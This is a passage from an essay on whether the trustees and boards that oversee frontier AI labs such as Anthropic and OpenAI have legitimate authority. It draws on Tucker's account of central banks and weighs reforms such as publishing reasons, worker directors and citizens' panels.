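A government shareholder has some claim to legitimacy that no trustee has, because voters chose the president who holds the veto. But voters choose a president on hundreds of issues at once, and officials may use the veto for purposes unrelated to safety. Americans are also only about 4% of the people a dangerous model could harm.

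Expertise is a limited reason to accept overseers' decisions. Anthropic says it chooses trustees for their expertise across a wide range of areas, and few people know more about financial crises than Ben Bernanke. But the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that someone who knows best is therefore entitled to rule. Expertise matters most in disputes about facts, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and much less in disputes about how much risk is worth taking for a faster cure for cancer.

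Fair procedure can help overseers secure compliance as well as a right to decide. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed about 1,500 people in Chicago about the police and courts. Those who thought officials had treated them fairly were more willing to accept a result that went against them. Most research of this kind relies on surveys, so it is weaker evidence of how people will act. Still, OpenAI's directors gave staff no details and no chance to hear Altman's side, so they had little reason to expect staff to be patient with them.

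A safety overseer can gain little legitimacy from good results, because its successes are invisible. If trustees hold back a model for six months and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether they prevented a disaster or wasted half a year. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues more generally that it would be "foolhardy" to rest an institution's legitimacy on continuous success, because every institution eventually makes a bad mistake and needs its legitimacy to survive it (Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*).

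### The comparison with central banks

Central bankers are the best-known unelected officials whose decisions nearly everyone accepts. They can raise interest rates knowing that some people will lose their jobs, and those people seldom question their right to do it. Anthropic's Trust invites the comparison, because when Bernanke joined, its chair, Neil Shah, called the expertise, independence and judgment Bernanke had shown at the Federal Reserve the standard for trustees.

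Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) sets out when elected politicians may hand authority to people they cannot easily control. For example, politicians who want to win an election are tempted to let inflation rise, so a legislature may sensibly give control of inflation to officials who don't face that temptation. Tucker requires the legislature to set a clear goal that outsiders can monitor, and the officials to publish their reasons and stay out of matters beyond their task. The officials answer to the legislature for how they do the job, and legislators answer to voters for delegating it. The legislature can also change or end the arrangement.

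Britain's system comes close to this. The government sets an inflation target of 2%, and if inflation strays from it by more than one percentage point, the Bank of England's governor must explain why in an open letter. The bank also publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee voted.

The case for insulating an AI overseer is similar, except that the temptation is quarterly revenue rather than the next election. *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, Money and Banking's review of the book, notes that Tucker also thinks some officials, including those who keep the financial system able to survive a crisis, have too little protection from politicians. Overseeing AI safety is probably closer to that job than to controlling inflation, because caution looks wasteful as long as things go well.

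The Trust does badly on Tucker's first condition. Anthropic wrote the goal itself, and Delaware law requires only that a public benefit corporation name some benefit. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is also too vague to monitor. A trustee could cite it to justify delaying a model or rushing the same model out ahead of a less careful rival's. Tucker considers a commitment to something this vague hardly a commitment. Experts interviewed in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

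Anthropic has tried to be more specific in its *Public Benefit Report*, which sets out five aims, which it calls pillars. One is that AI developers everywhere follow safe practices backed by law, and outsiders could check progress towards that fairly well. Another is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved, but there is no agreed way to measure this. A third includes democracies keeping the lead in AI, which is easier to track but is a political choice and could become a reason to develop AI faster. Anthropic wrote all five aims, so if they served as its overseers' mandate, the company would have set the terms of its own supervision.

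The trustees could adopt narrower goals of their own. They could promise, for example, that the board will see every safety test before a release, and that no model above a stated level of risk will go on sale until outside evaluators have reported. Anyone could later check whether they had kept these promises. But companies learn to satisfy only the letter of precise rules, a problem Tucker recognises in banking. The trustees would therefore still need a general duty to prevent serious harm, and they would have to explain how they applied it.

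The overseers could start publishing their reasons now. Tucker accepts a delay where immediate publication would do damage, so a dispute about an unreleased model could stay private for a year. He also values publication because he thinks insulated officials keep to their task mainly because they want the respect of the public and their peers. Bernanke's considerable reputation gives him a reason to keep to his task, but only if people hear about his decisions.

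The Trust does better on limits to its power. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, so it could hardly end up running the company. But Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute to its economic research. People would complain if a central banker helped a bank he supervised with its research, so trustees should probably leave such work to others.

Tucker also wants legislators to decide in advance on any large effects on who gains and who loses. Decisions about AI models often have such effects. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could then look for flaws in their software before everybody else. The restriction may well have been wise, but no legislature had decided who should get access first.

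The public's representatives have no direct way to end the Trust if it goes wrong. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule it, and they are among the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

A regulator could meet more of these conditions, because Congress would set its goal. Tucker doubts that Congress would set a clear one, because vague mandates save its members time and let them blame somebody else later. After the Supreme Court's June decision on removing agency heads, Congress probably can't protect an AI regulator from the president as it does the Federal Reserve. For now, an AI overseer in the United States can have either a public mandate or strong protection from politicians, but probably not both.

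### Companies already have unelected leaders

A defender of the Trust could reply that the public doesn't elect the people who run other powerful companies either. Mark Zuckerberg decides what billions of people see on Facebook and Instagram. A family trust elects most of the directors of The New York Times, and few readers think this makes the newspaper's decisions illegitimate.

But the public has other protections against most companies. A drug company's directors can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and no comparable rule yet binds AI labs. Readers who dislike The New York Times can cancel their subscriptions, but nobody can opt out of the consequences if a model helps someone release a pathogen.

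Ordinary directors also have less freedom than mission guardians. In the ABC News report, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, which may be an improvement but leaves more to their judgment. Even if share price is the wrong goal for a frontier lab, outsiders can monitor it, as Tucker requires.

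The defender is right that without the trustees, the power would go to the founders, whom nobody elected either. According to KSL, Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is another claim to rule by expertise. Trustees with no shares can be a worthwhile check on a chief executive even if their right to decide is imperfect, because the chief executive's right is no better.

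Stopping a company from putting strangers at risk also needs less justification than letting it do so. This is only a presumption, because delay can lead to deaths too if the model would have sped up medical research. It also does not support the trustees' authority when their directors approve a release. That approval might even reassure people who would otherwise have asked for a law.

### Whether staff and investors should decide

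Shareholders put in the money and lose it first if the company fails. Most employees and suppliers are owed amounts fixed by contract, while shareholders get whatever is left, so they have a reason to care how well the company does.

The argument for giving staff a say is partly moral. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if people have a right to govern themselves in a state, they have the same right in a company. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), proposes that large companies have two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, and that management need a majority in both. Under her scheme, OpenAI's staff would have had a formal say over Altman's future without needing to threaten to quit.

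Staff also know a lot, and there are many of them. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that larger groups can be more reliable than smaller ones. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. By this reasoning, 770 employees should be far more reliable than four directors.

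The theorem holds only if voters judge independently, and OpenAI's employees signed their letter knowing that colleagues were signing too. It also implies that if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because they have not seen the evidence, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. The people who choose to join a lab are also mostly those who believe in its work. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that there are "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people really think that what they are doing is good for humanity.

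The more serious objection is that neither shareholders nor staff bear most of the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing a model would add $50 billion to the value of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the lab and causing $100 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose only what the lab is worth, so their expected loss is about $1.5 billion, and they have a financial reason to vote for the release. The expected damage to the world is $100 billion, twice what the lab would gain. Shareholders and staff would suffer some of that damage, but only a tiny part of it, since they are a tiny part of the population. OpenAI's 770 employees, for example, were about one in every ten million people alive.

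The public does not elect Anthropic's directors, and the law on public benefit corporations does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic gave this lack of legal accountability as a reason for creating the Trust. But the public didn't choose the trustees either, and Fried and Reiter object that guardians of this kind answer only to themselves.

Staff therefore have a strong claim to decide matters that mainly affect them and to be heard on everything else, but only a weak claim to the final say on risks to other people. An overseer that ignores them will still fail, because it needs them to keep working at the company.

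### Publishing the rules and the reasons

The easiest remedy is openness. loops argued for it, saying that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models. A Wall Street Journal article, which Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called Anthropic's Trust opaque. Anthropic has since made a start by publishing the trust agreement.

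The trustees have not published their decisions. They could report each year whom they elected and why, what advice they gave, and whether the company took it. Meta's Oversight Board, a private body that reviews the removal of posts, already publishes the reasons for its rulings. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no time limit, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook settled on two years. People who hated the ruling could at least read the argument for it. However, Meta had agreed in advance to obey the board on individual posts, and the board has no say over who runs Meta.

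### Public appointment of trustees

Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees themselves, after notifying a committee of the company's board. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, is a member of that committee. Public bodies could fill some of the seats instead. The law professor Christopher Stone made a similar proposal in *Where the Law Ends* (1975), arguing that large companies should have directors who represent the general public.

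American experience with government-appointed directors is discouraging. The president used to appoint five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, a shareholder-owned mortgage company chartered by Congress. These directors did not prevent the accounting scandal that broke in 2004, and the Bush administration then stopped filling the seats. A minority of political appointees with no staff and no clear task is unlikely to restrain a chief executive.

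Germany has a better way to keep such appointments from becoming a means of political control. In 2014 its constitutional court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on the bodies that supervise ZDF, a public television broadcaster. If the same limit applied to the Trust, a government could fill only one of its five seats. Scientific academies, universities or courts could nominate people for other seats. A president or chief executive would find it harder to win over trustees from several sources, though those trustees might also find it harder to agree on dismissing anyone.

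### Directors elected by staff

A few seats on the board would give staff a say in decisions without the power to block them. In Denmark, the employees of a company with at least 35 staff can elect a third of the board. In Germany, workers fill a third of the supervisory board, which hires and dismisses top managers, once a company has more than 500 employees. Above 2,000 employees, they fill half, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2018 that employees elect at least 40% of the directors of very large American companies.

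*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, examines the effects of giving workers seats on company boards. Until August 1994, German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees generally had to give workers a third of the seats. Germany then dropped the rule for new companies of that size but kept it for existing ones, so the study compares companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with worker directors invested more. The study found no clear effect on profits and no sign that workers used the seats to raise their pay. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that people earn more at companies with worker directors, but mainly because those companies are larger and have stronger unions. These results should reassure investors who expect worker directors to ruin a company. Neither study looked at safety,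 or at what happens when a board wants to dismiss a popular chief executive.

In July 2022, Volkswagen's supervisory board, where workers' representatives hold half the seats, dismissed the chief executive, Herbert Diess. He had clashed repeatedly with those representatives, including over possible job cuts, and the families who control most of the votes had also turned against him. His successor took over within weeks and nobody walked out. But worker directors had also sat on the board while Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests, and they did not stop it.

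At Anthropic, staff could elect three of nine directors. The Trust would need five seats to keep its majority, and the founders would probably resist because they would have one seat instead of three. The Trust's directors could still dismiss a chief executive without the staff's votes. The advantage is that, right after a dismissal, the directors elected by staff could tell employees that they had seen the evidence, even if they couldn't reveal it.

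Half of OpenAI's board in 2023 worked at the company, but that did not persuade staff to accept the board's decision to remove Sam Altman. The staff had not elected Altman, Greg Brockman or Ilya Sutskever, and two of the three were subjects of the decision. Staff might have found an elected director more believable, but that director might also have warned Altman, or voted to keep him to please the staff. A secret ballot that excluded senior managers would reduce those risks a little.

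### Citizens' panels

Other reformers would consult assemblies of people chosen at random, as jurors are, and give them time and expert advice. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends such assemblies in *Open Democracy* (2020). In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya proposed that technology companies use them for contentious decisions.

Governments have tried citizens' panels with mixed results. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The recommendation gained its authority from that vote. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. A lab that convened a panel and ignored it would probably be less trusted than before.

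Panels are best suited to questions of value, such as how large a risk would justify withholding a useful model. If a panel settled that question for the Trust, the trustees would have a goal that the company had not written, which would partly meet Tucker's first condition. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. A trust that claims to act for humanity would need panels in many countries, and somebody other than the lab would have to pay for them and frame the questions.

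If a board dismissed its chief executive, a panel of a dozen citizens sworn to secrecy could also examine the decision. They could spend a month with the evidence and then publish a short finding on whether it supported the board's reasons. Jurors regularly decide whether people have lied, and they have no stake in the outcome. Employees might believe the panel more readily than they would believe the directors, but the finding would come too late if too many of them had already left.
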